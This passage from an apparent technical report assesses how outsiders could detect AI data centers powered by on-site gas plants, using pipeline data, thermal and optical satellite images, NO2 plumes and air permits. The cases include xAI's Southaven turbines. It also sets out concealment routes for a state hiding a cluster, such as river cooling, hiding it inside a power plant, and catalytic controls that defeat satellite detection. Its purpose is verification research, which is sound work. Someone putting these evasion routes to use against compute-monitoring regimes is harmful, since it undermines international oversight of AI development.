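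A gas contract can also name a company other than the one running the data center. In Louisiana, an Energy Transfer subsidiary is building a 13.2-mile pipeline to power plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus through the grid. Entergy, the local utility, is the gas customer, so its contract wouldn't identify Meta. An off-grid developer could similarly keep its name off the contract by having a separate power company buy the gas.

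Outside the United States, flow data can be much harder to get. EU transparency rules cover most points on the main gas network, but operators may combine the figures for points that serve a single final customer, which would hide the flow to an individual data center. In countries where a state company owns the pipelines, the government can treat gas flows as a state secret. Foreign intelligence services could still photograph a pipeline's construction, but to learn how much gas it carried, they would need a source inside the pipeline company or a way to measure the heat from burning the gas.

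## Heat and visible equipment

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the reference cluster releases about 130 MW of heat at full power, wherever its electricity comes from. Generating that electricity also wastes heat, which escapes at distant power plants if the cluster uses the grid but beside the data halls if it uses on-site turbines. At 35 percent efficiency, turbines burn 371 MW of gas to supply the cluster and release 241 MW of that as waste heat. The site's total heat output is then 371 MW, nearly three times what it would be on grid power.

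Water vapor carries away about 36 MW of the turbines' heat without making the exhaust any hotter. Nearly all the rest, about 200 MW, leaves through the stacks in hot gas. Other generators waste less heat and release it at lower temperatures. The table gives typical values for generators producing 130 MW, including a combined-cycle plant, which uses its turbines' exhaust to make steam that generates more power.

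| Power supply | Efficiency | Heat from generators | Total heat at the site | Exhaust temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | – | None | 130 MW | – |
| Simple-cycle turbines | 35% | 241 MW | 371 MW | 450–600 °C |
| Reciprocating engines | 40% | 195 MW | 325 MW | 350–500 °C |
| Solid-oxide fuel cells | 50% | 130 MW | 260 MW | 100–350 °C |
| Combined-cycle plant | 50% | 130 MW | 260 MW | 80–120 °C |

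Data center cooling equipment usually blows out air only 10 to 20 °C warmer than the air outside. Thermal radiation rises steeply with temperature, so a surface at 500 °C radiates about 50 times as much energy per square meter as ground at 15 °C, while a surface at 30 °C radiates about 1.2 times as much. A simple-cycle turbine's exhaust stack is therefore far brighter in a thermal image than anything else at a data center.

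However, the image captures only a small part of the plant's heat. Most of the heat rises with the exhaust gas and mixes into the air, while the camera mainly records the hot metal in and around the stack. If four turbines each have a stack opening 3 meters across, the openings together radiate only about 0.6 MW of the 241 MW.

### Counting generators in satellite photographs

Ordinary photographs are better for counting generators. In the sharpest commercial satellite images, each pixel covers about 30 centimeters of ground, so a turbine trailer 2.6 meters wide spans eight or nine pixels. An analyst can look for rows of trailers, exhaust stacks, and the long halls that sometimes house piston engines, along with the engines' radiators, which look like flat boxes with fans on top. Large batteries sit in rows of white containers. A fenced gas yard holds the pipes, filters and valves that lower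 the pressure of the incoming gas.

The number of machines depends mostly on their size. The table leaves out spares.

| Generator | Rating of each | Units for 130 MW | How well an analyst can count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mobile turbine | 35 MW | 4 | Easily, from the trailers and stacks |
| Smaller mobile turbine | 16.5 MW | 8 | Easily, from the trailers and stacks |
| Gas engine | 4.25 MW | 31 | Easily in separate containers; in a hall, only from stacks and radiators |
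| Small gas generator | 0.45 MW | 289 | Roughly, by counting rows and multiplying |

Counting errors matter more for large machines. Missing one 35 MW turbine would overlook enough power for about 27,000 H100s, compared with about 350 for a 0.45 MW generator. Some new turbines may also be harder to recognize. Thomas describes a 42 MW model from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer, that comes in a package about the size of a shipping container.

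Counting works well on plants under construction. At a data center in New Albany, Ohio, the developer EdgeConneX is installing 32 engines totaling 126 MW, almost exactly the reference cluster's load. Thomas could see 18 of them, or about 71 MW of installed capacity, in satellite images from May 2026. The images couldn't show whether any of the engines had run.

### Estimating a data center's load from its cooling

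A generator count sets only an upper limit on the computing, but cooling equipment gives a second estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI development, uses it to estimate the size of large AI data centers. Analysts identify the type of cooling in satellite images, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then gives each unit's capacity:

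computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, and the water flow in the building's permit implies almost the same figure. Five or six towers of that size would be enough to cool the reference cluster.

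Epoch estimates that its figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. When Epoch could check the model against another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. The model may be somewhat less accurate than this suggests, because Epoch adjusted it using the same comparisons. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch treated air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much. An analyst could also mistake the radiators of gas engines for computer cooling equipment, because both have rows of fans.

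Epoch therefore checks the cooling estimate against permits, company statements and the site's electrical equipment. Stargate Abilene has both gas turbines and a substation. Estimates of the total power for each building there, from six sources, ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

Estimating computing from power also requires an assumption about the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 10 percent more power for computing than xAI's Colossus 2, but 26 percent less computing, because the chips differ. The sites in Epoch's catalogue also typically use, on average, only 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity.

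Colossus 2 shows why it helps to estimate the power plant and the cooling separately. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling there, despite Musk's claim of a gigawatt. The turbines that Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* showed running that month were estimated at 275 MW. The two estimates roughly agree, even though they rely on different equipment in different US states.

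By August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated 946 MW of computing power from satellite images, drone images, company statements and the cooling model. The turbines at Southaven had a capacity of about 1,775 MW in July. An analyst who assumed all of that capacity powered chips would have overestimated the computing power by almost 90 percent.

### How pixel size limits thermal images

How well a thermal camera can tell running equipment from idle equipment depends on the size of its pixels.

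NASA's Landsat satellites provide free thermal images with pixels 100 meters wide, each of which averages everything inside it. If a hot object covers a fraction f of a pixel, the sensor records

L = f × B(hot) + (1 − f) × B(ground)

where B is the radiation that a surface gives off at the sensor's wavelength. Take one stack opening 3 meters across, at 500 °C, surrounded by ground at 15 °C. The opening covers about 7 of the pixel's 10,000 square meters, so f is 0.0007. At 11 micrometers, close to the wavelength that Landsat uses, the opening radiates about 21 times as much per square meter as the ground. The extra radiation raises the pixel's apparent temperature by only 0.9 °C. Bare soil and grass can easily differ by more than that on a sunny morning. Four such stacks in the same pixel would raise it by about 3.5 °C, enough to notice if an analyst had earlier images of the same spot.

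The pixel also doesn't show what caused the rise, since about 560 square meters of cooling equipment at 30 °C would cause the same rise as the stack. Comparing two wavelengths can distinguish the two, because very hot objects emit a much larger share of their radiation at short wavelengths than warm ones do. At 4 micrometers, the stack radiates about 2,500 times as much as the ground, so a small hot source stands out more there than a large warm one.

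The British company SatVu uses this shorter range, with pixels 3.5 meters wide. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), its chief executive, Anthony Baker, compares SatVu's images with those from Landsat and Europe's Copernicus program: "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." The same stack opening would fill more than half of one SatVu pixel, which would read about 420 °C. If the opening fell across four pixels, each would read about 270 °C. Haze and lens blur would lower these values, but the stack would still be easy to tell from a cooling unit at 30 °C.

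Infrequent satellite passes also limit thermal monitoring. The two working Landsat satellites together photograph a place every eight days, normally at the same time in the morning. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared, although SatVu promises oversight "regardless of weather" on its marketing page, *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*. If half the passes are cloudy, a usable image comes about every 16 days, and a plant could start, stop and restart between two images. Thermal cameras can work at night, when the ground is cooler and sunlight doesn't distort the reading. SatVu plans eight satellites, and Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports that a future constellation could photograph a site up to 20 times a day.

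Aircraft and drones get much closer than satellites, so their thermal cameras can resolve individual stacks and fans. They can also fly below clouds and return whenever their operator chooses, but only where the government lets them fly.

### Thermal images of data centers and gas plants

In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a data center, a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) describes the image as showing heat from cooling systems, substations and other electrical equipment. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the image came from HotSat-1, a test satellite whose camera had since failed. HotSat-1 worked for only six months in 2023, so the image was not recent.

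Its successor, HotSat-2, went into orbit on March 30, 2026, and SatVu declared it operational on June 29, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*. The satellite's images showed activity at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the authorities announced it.

For on-site power, the most useful HotSat-2 images are of Golden Pass, a terminal on the Texas coast that liquefies natural gas for export. SatVu's *Hot or Not* reports heat along the terminal's rows of air coolers and at the exhaust stacks of the gas turbines that drive its compressors. SatVu matched the hot spots to the known equipment layout and concluded that the first production line was running. Generating turbines have similar exhausts, so the same satellite should be able to show which turbines at a data center are running. The terminal's own power plant gave only a "limited but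 clearly discernible" signal, so some plants may appear fainter than a simple-cycle stack. SatVu is a vendor describing its own product, and it already knew what each piece of equipment did, which someone searching for hidden sites would not.

Free data from weather satellites can track a site for much longer. Friedland and Holloway (2025), in *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector*, use VIIRS Nightfire, a data set that estimates the temperature of hot sources at night. For Freeport LNG, another Texas export terminal, they plot the temperature and brightness of its flares and the amount of gas burned from 2012 to 2021. They leave the heat of data centers to future work. Flares are much easier to detect than turbines because, at 1.6 micrometers, one of the wavelengths Nightfire relies on, a flare at 1,500 °C radiates about 700 times as much per square meter as a stack at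 500 °C. Each pixel is about 750 meters wide, so a flare at a nearby oil well could hide the turbines of a self-powered cluster in the same pixel. This matters in Texas, where developers put many of these clusters close to gas fields.

Investors pay for similar evidence to learn whether a data center has opened on time. SynMax, an energy data company, flew a thermal drone over Stargate Abilene after its first two buildings had started up in July 2025. It found heat across all the cooling equipment and called this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on Nvidia chips. That claim goes too far, because warm coolers show only that something inside is using electricity, and the Rockdale mine has warm coolers too. SynMax must have identified the chips from other sources. SynMax (2026) sent another drone in March 2026 to the self-powered data center at Vineland, New Jersey, because it doubted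 that the site had opened by its announced date.

### Searching for sites that nobody has announced

In all these cases, the analyst already knew where to look. Finding unknown sites is much harder, and most of the evidence about it comes from ordinary photographs of sites whose owners weren't hiding them.

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. This result is the main support for their view that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

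Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites they tested, which makes a perfect score above 10 MW less reassuring. If there were ten, a program that normally misses a quarter of such sites would still find all of them about once in 18 tries. They also don't give a false-alarm rate. The United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce almost 6,000 false leads. They warn that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

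They also give a physical reason for a limit near that size. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of towers is suspicious. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

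Epoch's catalogue is another indication of how much AI computing can be found from public evidence. In November 2025, it covered about 15 percent of the AI computing that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media. By November 6, 2026, Epoch's own estimate was 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. A copy of the catalogue from late November lists 96 sites with 15.1 GW of power for computing, an average of 157 MW each.

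The remaining 55 percent isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of the sites in its catalogue are in the United States. The 45 percent also doesn't measure how well people can find data centers in satellite images, because Epoch usually learns of a site from the news, a company or another database before looking for it in images. But it has also found some by sight. While studying a Meta site in Ohio, its analysts noticed Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby. Another time, they knew only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and found them by looking for newly cleared land and buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. These cases suggest that a person can find data centers in a county by looking through satellite images, if the owner builds to a familiar design.

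Images can also show data centers in countries that publish few permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* includes a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, among its cases.

High-resolution thermal satellites are poorly suited to a wide search. A SatVu image covers 16 square kilometers, so photographing Texas once would take more than 40,000 images. A government could use cheap, coarse images to find newly cleared land, then ordinary high-resolution photographs to look for cooling equipment, and save thermal images for the sites that still look suspicious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that governments could locate large data centers within days or weeks. That seems plausible for sites as visible as those in Epoch's catalogue, but Epoch took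 a year to increase its coverage from 15 to 45 percent, though with far fewer people than an intelligence service has.

### Whether on-site power makes a cluster easier to find

On-site power adds equipment to look for, but it also removes some of the features analysts normally use to recognize data centers. Epoch looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together. It expects a substation even at sites that generate their own power, because nearly all of them eventually connect to the grid. A permanently off-grid cluster would need transformers and switches, but no transmission line would lead to them. Its main generators might replace the rows of backup diesels. An analyst or program trained on grid-connected sites could miss it.

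Hot exhaust doesn't identify a data center either. The United States has thousands of gas-fired power plants and pipeline compressor stations, and many factories have turbines or engines. A 10 MW cluster, at the lower limit of Clymer's successful detections, would need one mobile turbine, three engines or 23 small generators. Many industrial sites have that much generating equipment. The generators can also be some distance from the computers, as they are at Southaven.

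These features are more revealing in combination. If four turbines run day and night, have no transmission line to carry their power away, and stand beside a windowless building with 130 MW of cooling, there are few explanations other than a data center or a cryptocurrency mine. Repeated thermal images would help distinguish the plant from one that runs only when the grid needs it. But an analyst would notice all this only by examining the site closely, and the cooling alone would already have made a building of that size a candidate.

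The benefit is clearer for a site already under suspicion. As at Southaven, a monitor can count the generators and see which are running, information they could not get from a substation. This gives a range for the generators' output rather than an exact figure, and the size of the cooling system can narrow that range.

A government hiding a self-powered cluster would have more heat to deal with. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask, but they note that a country could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Moving the reference cluster's 130 MW of heat into a river would take about 6 cubic meters of water a second if the water warmed by 5 °C. The warm water could itself give the site away. The National reports that SatVu images of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site revealed more activity when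 the reactors were using river water for cooling. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite and aerial images to help most when combined with inspections, and they concede that an underwater or otherwise well-hidden data center would be hard to find.

Gas turbines add about 380 kilograms of hot exhaust a second, which has to reach the open air even if the machines are underground. Mixing it with ten times as much outside air would cool it to within about 45 °C of the surrounding air, and some warships cool their turbine exhaust this way. Fuel cells or a combined-cycle plant would leave less heat to disguise. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of a covert nuclear reactor, since reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. A reactor has no hot exhaust, but at a typical efficiency of one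 third it would release about 260 MW of waste heat into water or air, on top of the 130 MW from the chips.

Putting a data center inside an existing power plant might hide it better than any of these. Wasil and colleagues list this as a way to evade energy monitoring, and it would also work against thermal cameras. A 1,000 MW gas plant already has hot stacks, a gas yard and a legitimate reason to be running. If it diverted 13 percent of its output to the reference cluster, it would burn no more gas and its stacks would look the same. The only new heat would be the cluster's 130 MW, at temperatures close to those of the plant's other cooling equipment.

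## Exhaust gases measured from the ground, the air and space

The exhaust that carries away a gas plant's heat also contains gases that a monitor can measure. Burning natural gas produces carbon dioxide, and the flame's heat combines nitrogen and oxygen from the air into nitrogen oxides (NOx). Some methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, passes through unburned. Satellites have detected the NOx from xAI's turbines at Southaven. A plant sized for the reference cluster would be much harder to detect, especially if its owner installed modern pollution controls.

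### From absorbed sunlight to an emission rate

NOx is a mixture of nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). Satellites measure the NO₂ because it absorbs sunlight in a recognizable pattern. A spectrometer in orbit splits the sunlight reflected from the ground into its wavelengths, and the amount of light missing at certain wavelengths shows how much NO₂ was in the light's path. Analysts express the result as a column, the number of molecules above each square centimeter of ground.

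Most of the evidence on xAI comes from two satellite instruments. TEMPO, a NASA instrument in geostationary orbit, scans the contiguous United States every hour during daylight, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometers. TROPOMI, on a European satellite, covers the whole world but passes over each place only once a day, in the early afternoon.

To find how far NO₂ exceeded its normal background, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared TEMPO scans of Southaven from April to July 2026 with scans from the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. Within 5 kilometers of the turbines, the NO₂ column had risen by 1.1 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter relative to the surrounding area, about 49 percent of its earlier average.

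Wind speed turns that excess into an emission rate, because the wind keeps removing gas that the turbines then have to replace:

emission rate = extra gas in the area × wind speed ÷ distance to the edge

Over the whole circle, the increase is about 66 kg of NO₂, or 91 kg of NOx at the usual ratio of NOx to NO₂. A wind of 3 meters per second carries gas 5 kilometers in 28 minutes, so the turbines would have to emit about 200 kg of NOx an hour to sustain that increase. Any error in the wind speed carries over to this estimate, since doubling the wind speed doubles the estimated emissions.

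In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) use a more careful version of this method. They rotate each cloud-free scan so that the wind always blows in the same direction, then average two weeks of scans, which brings out a plume too faint to see in a single scan. After subtracting the NO₂ pattern from before the turbines arrived, they add up the excess along lines across the plume and multiply by the wind speed. They tested the method on seven US power plants that measure their own emissions continuously. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the researchers multiplied their Southaven estimates by 1.78.

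### Disputed measurements around Colossus 1

The first studies of xAI's exhaust focused on Colossus 1, in a heavily industrial part of Memphis, and reached different conclusions. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) reports an analysis that University of Tennessee researchers did for TIME magazine, using public satellite data to compare NO₂ levels before and after June 2024. The average rose by 3 percent, but peak levels rose by 79 percent right beside the data center and by 9 percent in Boxtown, the nearest neighborhood.

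A before-and-after comparison can't show by itself that the turbines caused the peaks. A few days of still air or another polluter could also raise them. TVA's Allen power plant is 1.7 kilometers from Colossus 1, and Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk's Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits* also mentions a refinery and a steel company in the area. Qiang and colleagues compared autumn 2024 with autumn 2023 at Colossus 1 and found a small increase, with a margin of error extending to zero. They did not attribute it to xAI because Allen's emissions could have changed too.

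In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis found that the data center had little effect on air quality in the surrounding neighborhoods. They entered xAI's reported emissions into a computer model of how pollution spreads. The model predicted that fine particles would increase by about 1 percent and that NO₂ would stay well below the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles, and a laboratory's measurements in Boxtown over two days in June 2025 roughly matched the model.

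These findings don't necessarily contradict the University of Tennessee's. The largest increase in the Tennessee analysis was beside the site, while the Memphis team studied neighborhoods 4 and 11 kilometers away and used satellites to look for particles rather than NO₂. A bigger weakness of the Memphis study is that it relies on the company's own figures. The Daily Memphian included this condition in its headline, *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true*. xAI's permit application covered only 15 of the 35 turbines on site. Two days of measurements are also too few to show what happens when the wind or the number of running turbines changes.

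In June 2025 the city announced that its own tests for ten pollutants had found none at a dangerous level (De Chant, 2025, *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions*). SELC replied that the tests had left out a key pollutant. 512 Pixels, a technology blog, reported that a local group, Memphis Community Against Pollution, then planned to install its own sensors.

### What the satellites found at Southaven

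The evidence from Southaven is much stronger, partly because the plant is so large. By July 2026, the Nashville public radio station WPLN was reporting that the plant produced more NOx than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas.

Qiang and colleagues tested whether something else could explain the rise in NO₂. Two nearby power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to account for it. The increase lay downwind of the turbines and grew as xAI added machines without catalytic controls. NO₂ had not risen during construction before the turbines arrived. TROPOMI also showed an increase, and Southaven's was by far the most unusual among 656 urban locations across the country.

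They also searched the contiguous United States for lasting increases in NO₂ without specifying a location in advance. Southaven ranked first in all 12 ranked versions of the search that used the full period from April to July. In all 52 ranked versions for that season, it ranked first or second, and only a wildfire in Colorado ever ranked above it. This is better evidence that outsiders could find an undeclared plant than the photographs and thermal images of Southaven, because the people who took those already knew the address. But NO₂ can't show what a plant is powering, so a new gas plant serving the grid could produce the same signal.

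The ground network would have missed the plant. The nearest official NO₂ monitors are 25 and 28 kilometers away, and satellite data showed no detectable increase above either of them.

The two teams disagree about how much the turbines emitted. Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 kg an hour, and estimated that emissions averaged 870 kg an hour after February 2026. Qiang and colleagues calculated emissions from the turbine models, their running hours and their expected emissions per megawatt-hour. Their result was 216 kg an hour for April to July, about a quarter of the satellite estimate.

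The lower figure seems more likely, though neither is certain. Gas deliveries to the site from mid-July to September imply between 181 and 309 kg an hour, and the rough calculation above gives about 200, or 350 with Gauld and colleagues' correction. Their December estimate is also hard to explain, because the 27 turbines on site in January would have emitted only 176 kg an hour at full power, based on Earthjustice's estimate of 1,700 tons a year. The correction comes from seven remote power plants and may not apply to a city. However, the lower estimates assume that Southaven's turbines run about as cleanly as similar ones tested elsewhere, and they may not. Public stack tests of the Southaven turbines would help settle the question.

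### Whether a satellite would detect the reference cluster

The reference cluster's NOx emissions depend mostly on its pollution controls. The main one is selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst that turns NOx into nitrogen and water.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the detection threshold for a plant in Southaven is about 101 kg an hour with four months of TEMPO data. A plant emitting at that rate has only about an even chance of being detected, and an 80 percent chance takes 150 kg an hour. Other pollution near Memphis makes the data noisy. The uncertainty was about a quarter as large at a rural data center site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which suggests a threshold of roughly 27 kg an hour there if the wind disperses the gas at a similar rate.

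Averaging over a longer period reduces random noise, but halving the noise takes four times as much data. The table gives the time needed for a 50% chance of detecting the cluster, calculated from this relationship.

| Turbines supplying 130 MW | NOx per kWh | NOx per hour | Time needed near Memphis | Time needed in rural Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southaven units without SCR | 0.46 g | 60 kg | 11 months | Under 4 months |
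| Rate implied by Earthjustice's figures (1,700 tons a year from 495 MW) | 0.36 g | 46 kg | 19 months | Under 4 months |
| Moderate controls | 0.10 g | 13 kg | 20 years | 18 months |
| Southaven units with SCR | 0.04 g | 5 kg | Over 100 years | 9 years |
| Rate in stack tests at Abilene | 0.02 g | 3 kg | Over 100 years | Over 30 years |

An analyst would also need a record of about the same length from before the plant started, and errors that don't average out could make detection impossible. TEMPO could therefore detect a cluster without emission controls within a season in a clean rural area, but would need a year or more near a large city. If the cluster uses SCR, detection is unrealistic in either place.

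The threshold near Memphis is based on the lower emissions estimate. If Gauld and colleagues' estimate is right, the threshold rises to about 410 kg an hour, but each uncontrolled turbine also emits four times as much as the lower estimate implies. In both cases, a plant would need about 220 MW of uncontrolled generation for TEMPO to detect it in four months. That is enough to power 170,000 H100s, not counting cooling.

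These thresholds apply to a single site that is already suspected. A search of the whole country would need a much stronger signal, because an increase just large enough to be significant at one site would appear by chance in thousands of other places. Qiang and colleagues' late-summer search covered 227,072 grid cells. If each cell had a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 5,700 would produce a false alarm.

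TEMPO can't observe China or the Gulf states, so monitoring there would depend on TROPOMI or similar instruments. The extra NO₂ that TROPOMI measured at Southaven varied between 0.05 and 0.21 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter from 2019 to 2025, then rose by 0.79 in 2026. Scaling that rise in proportion to emissions, a source of 46 kg an hour would add about 0.17, which is about the difference between the highest and lowest earlier years. One season of TROPOMI data therefore probably wouldn't be enough to detect the reference cluster in a similar place.

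Sharper cameras, such as those on Landsat and Sentinel-2, help less than one would expect from their small pixels. The nitrogen oxides in fresh exhaust are mostly nitric oxide, which takes about 15 minutes to turn into NO₂. In that time, a wind of 3 meters per second carries the plume almost 3 kilometers and dilutes it.

### Carbon dioxide and methane

A plant's carbon dioxide emissions depend on how much fuel it burns, so catalytic controls hardly change them. At 35 percent efficiency, the reference cluster's turbines would emit about 67 tonnes an hour. Qiang and colleagues assume a lower efficiency for some of Southaven's turbines, at which the cluster would emit 77 tonnes an hour. Fuel cells at 50 percent efficiency would emit about 47 tonnes.

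Methane emissions depend mainly on the slip rate, the share of fuel that passes through unburned. Piston engines at 40 percent efficiency would burn about 20 tonnes of methane an hour to power the cluster, so each 1 percent of slip would release about 200 kg an hour. At Stargate Frontier, where Holbrook and colleagues report more than 500 large engines, 1 percent slip would release over 2 tonnes an hour at full computing load.

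Both quantities are much larger than the cluster's NOx emissions, but the air already contains far more carbon dioxide and methane than NO₂. The table shows how much each gas would increase above its background in a wind of 3 meters per second, with 1 percent methane slip. For NO₂, the background is Southaven's average before the turbines arrived.

| Gas | Emissions per hour | Increase in a plume 5 km wide | Increase in a plume 100 m wide |
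|---|---|---|---|
| NO₂, from uncontrolled turbines | 46 kg of NOx | 36% | Little NO₂ has formed yet |
| Carbon dioxide, from turbines | 67 tonnes | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Methane, from engines | 200 kg | 0.03% | 1.7% |

An instrument with pixels several kilometers wide is unlikely to detect the carbon dioxide. A 0.02 percent increase is less than 0.1 parts per million, while plants change the background by several parts per million over the seasons. A satellite with pixels tens of meters wide would have a better chance because it can measure the plume before it spreads. Satellites built to find methane leaks, such as GHGSat's, use small pixels for this reason.

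Such a satellite would need to detect an increase of less than 2 percent to find the methane from 1 percent slip. In a gas field, leaking wells and compressors could produce the same signal. Carbon dioxide would be more useful if a satellite could measure it precisely enough. A plume of 67 tonnes an hour would indicate about 130 MW of simple-cycle turbines, whether or not they had catalytic controls.

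Infrared cameras on the ground can show these plumes from much closer. The environmental group Oilfield Witness filmed Colossus 1 with one, and Gas Outlook describes the video as evidence that the site was emitting methane. But hot exhaust also glows in infrared, so a bright plume doesn't prove a large methane leak, and the video gives no emission rate.

### Why cleaner plants are harder to detect

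Pollution controls that protect the neighbors also remove the signal that satellites measure best. xAI's permanent plant at Southaven will have 41 turbines totaling about 1,240 MW, all with SCR. Its permit allows it to emit about 47 kg of NOx an hour, which Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect. The reference cluster would emit almost the same amount from uncontrolled turbines with about a tenth of Southaven's capacity.

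The effect is already apparent at Stargate Abilene, where a permit application lists ten turbines, each with SCR, and Qiang and colleagues found no significant change in NO₂ from April to July 2026. The site had 360 MW of turbines in operation by mid-2026, almost three times the reference cluster's load.

SCR is also cheap compared with the value of the computing. Qiang and colleagues estimate that on new turbines it costs $13,100 to $14,300 per metric ton of NOx removed. Cutting the uncontrolled cluster's 46 kg an hour by 90 percent would cost about $5 million a year, a little more than one day's rent at the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius. The catalyst would let some ammonia through, at most about 3 kg an hour at the limits in xAI's permit.

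Developers have good reasons to install SCR even if they have nothing to hide. Many permits require it, and Qiang and colleagues estimate that Southaven's turbines cause 4.4 premature deaths a year and that SCR on the remaining units would prevent 88 percent of them. No government could reasonably ask operators to keep polluting so that their plants remain detectable by satellite. The plants that are easiest to detect from space will therefore tend to be those that developers built in a hurry with whatever turbines they could get. A government planning a secret cluster years ahead could order clean equipment from the start.

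Fuel cells produce very little NOx because they have no flame. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the developers of Project Jupiter and of a Nebius site in New Jersey switched to them because of permit delays. A fuel cell plant would still give off carbon dioxide and heat. It would also need a gas supply, which a pipeline operator could measure far more precisely than any satellite could measure the exhaust.

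## Air permits and other public filings

A gas plant whose emissions are too low for satellites to detect usually still needs an air permit. In the United States, state or county regulators issue most air permits under federal rules, and the applications are generally public. The applications often describe a plant months before construction, in more detail than a photograph can. But companies apply for plants they hope to build, so the applications also cover thousands of megawatts of capacity that may never exist.

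### What an application discloses

Applicants for air permits list the number, model and size of their generators, the fuel and running hours, and the expected emissions of each pollutant, because regulators need these details to judge how much pollution a plant could release. They also identify the site and the companies responsible.

One example is Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The New Mexico Environment Department's draft *New Source Review Permit* (July 2026) gives the power plant's coordinates, its owner (Yucca Growth Infrastructure), its operator (Bloom Energy) and a mailing address in Austin, Texas. In a supporting document, the department lists 260 kW and 325 kW fuel cell units with a total of 2,275 exhaust stacks, and says they will power a nearby data center.

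Neither Oracle nor OpenAI is the owner or operator, so a search of those fields for well-known AI companies would miss the plant. Addresses can help connect companies. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* lists the same Austin suite for Acoma LLC, which applied for a permit for an earlier version of the plant. A shared address is only a lead, because unrelated companies can use the same office.

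Public notices contain less detail than permit applications. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *DEP to Host Public Meeting and Hearing on Proposed Aligned.AI Data Center* (2026) gives the applicant, the road, the permit number and the hearing date, but not the number or type of generators, so an outsider has to get the application to find those.

### Which permits a plant needs

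The main test is the plant's potential to emit, which is how many tons of a pollutant it would release in a year if every generator ran constantly at full output. An enforceable limit on running hours, fuel or emissions lowers that figure. Holbrook and colleagues identify NOx and carbon monoxide as the pollutants that matter most for gas generators. The table gives the rules for a simple-cycle plant in an area that meets federal air standards. Tons are US short tons, about 907 kg each.

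| Permit | When a plant needs it | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| None (temporary engine exemption) | Portable piston engines on site for less than 12 months | Usually nothing |
| Minor construction permit | Below 250 tons a year of every pollutant | The application and draft permit, normally with 30 days for comments |
| Major-source construction permit | 250 tons a year or more of any pollutant | Also pollution modeling, a review of control technology and usually a year of air measurements |
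| Title V operating permit | 100 tons a year or more, on top of the construction permit | All the plant's requirements in one document, then regular monitoring reports |

A plant doesn't have to apply for its Title V permit until 12 months after it starts up, so the permit is of little use for finding new sites. It is more useful for tracking a known site, because a permitted operator must report monitoring results at least every six months.

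The major-source threshold is lower for some equipment and places. EPA applies a 100-ton threshold to combined-cycle plants because it classes them as steam power plants. The NOx threshold can also be lower in areas with too much ozone. It is 100 tons in Northern Virginia and Phoenix, 50 in Chicago, Salt Lake City and Las Vegas, and 25 in Dallas and Houston. A plant that counts as a major source in such an area has to pay other polluters to cut 1.1 to 1.5 tons of emissions for every ton it adds.

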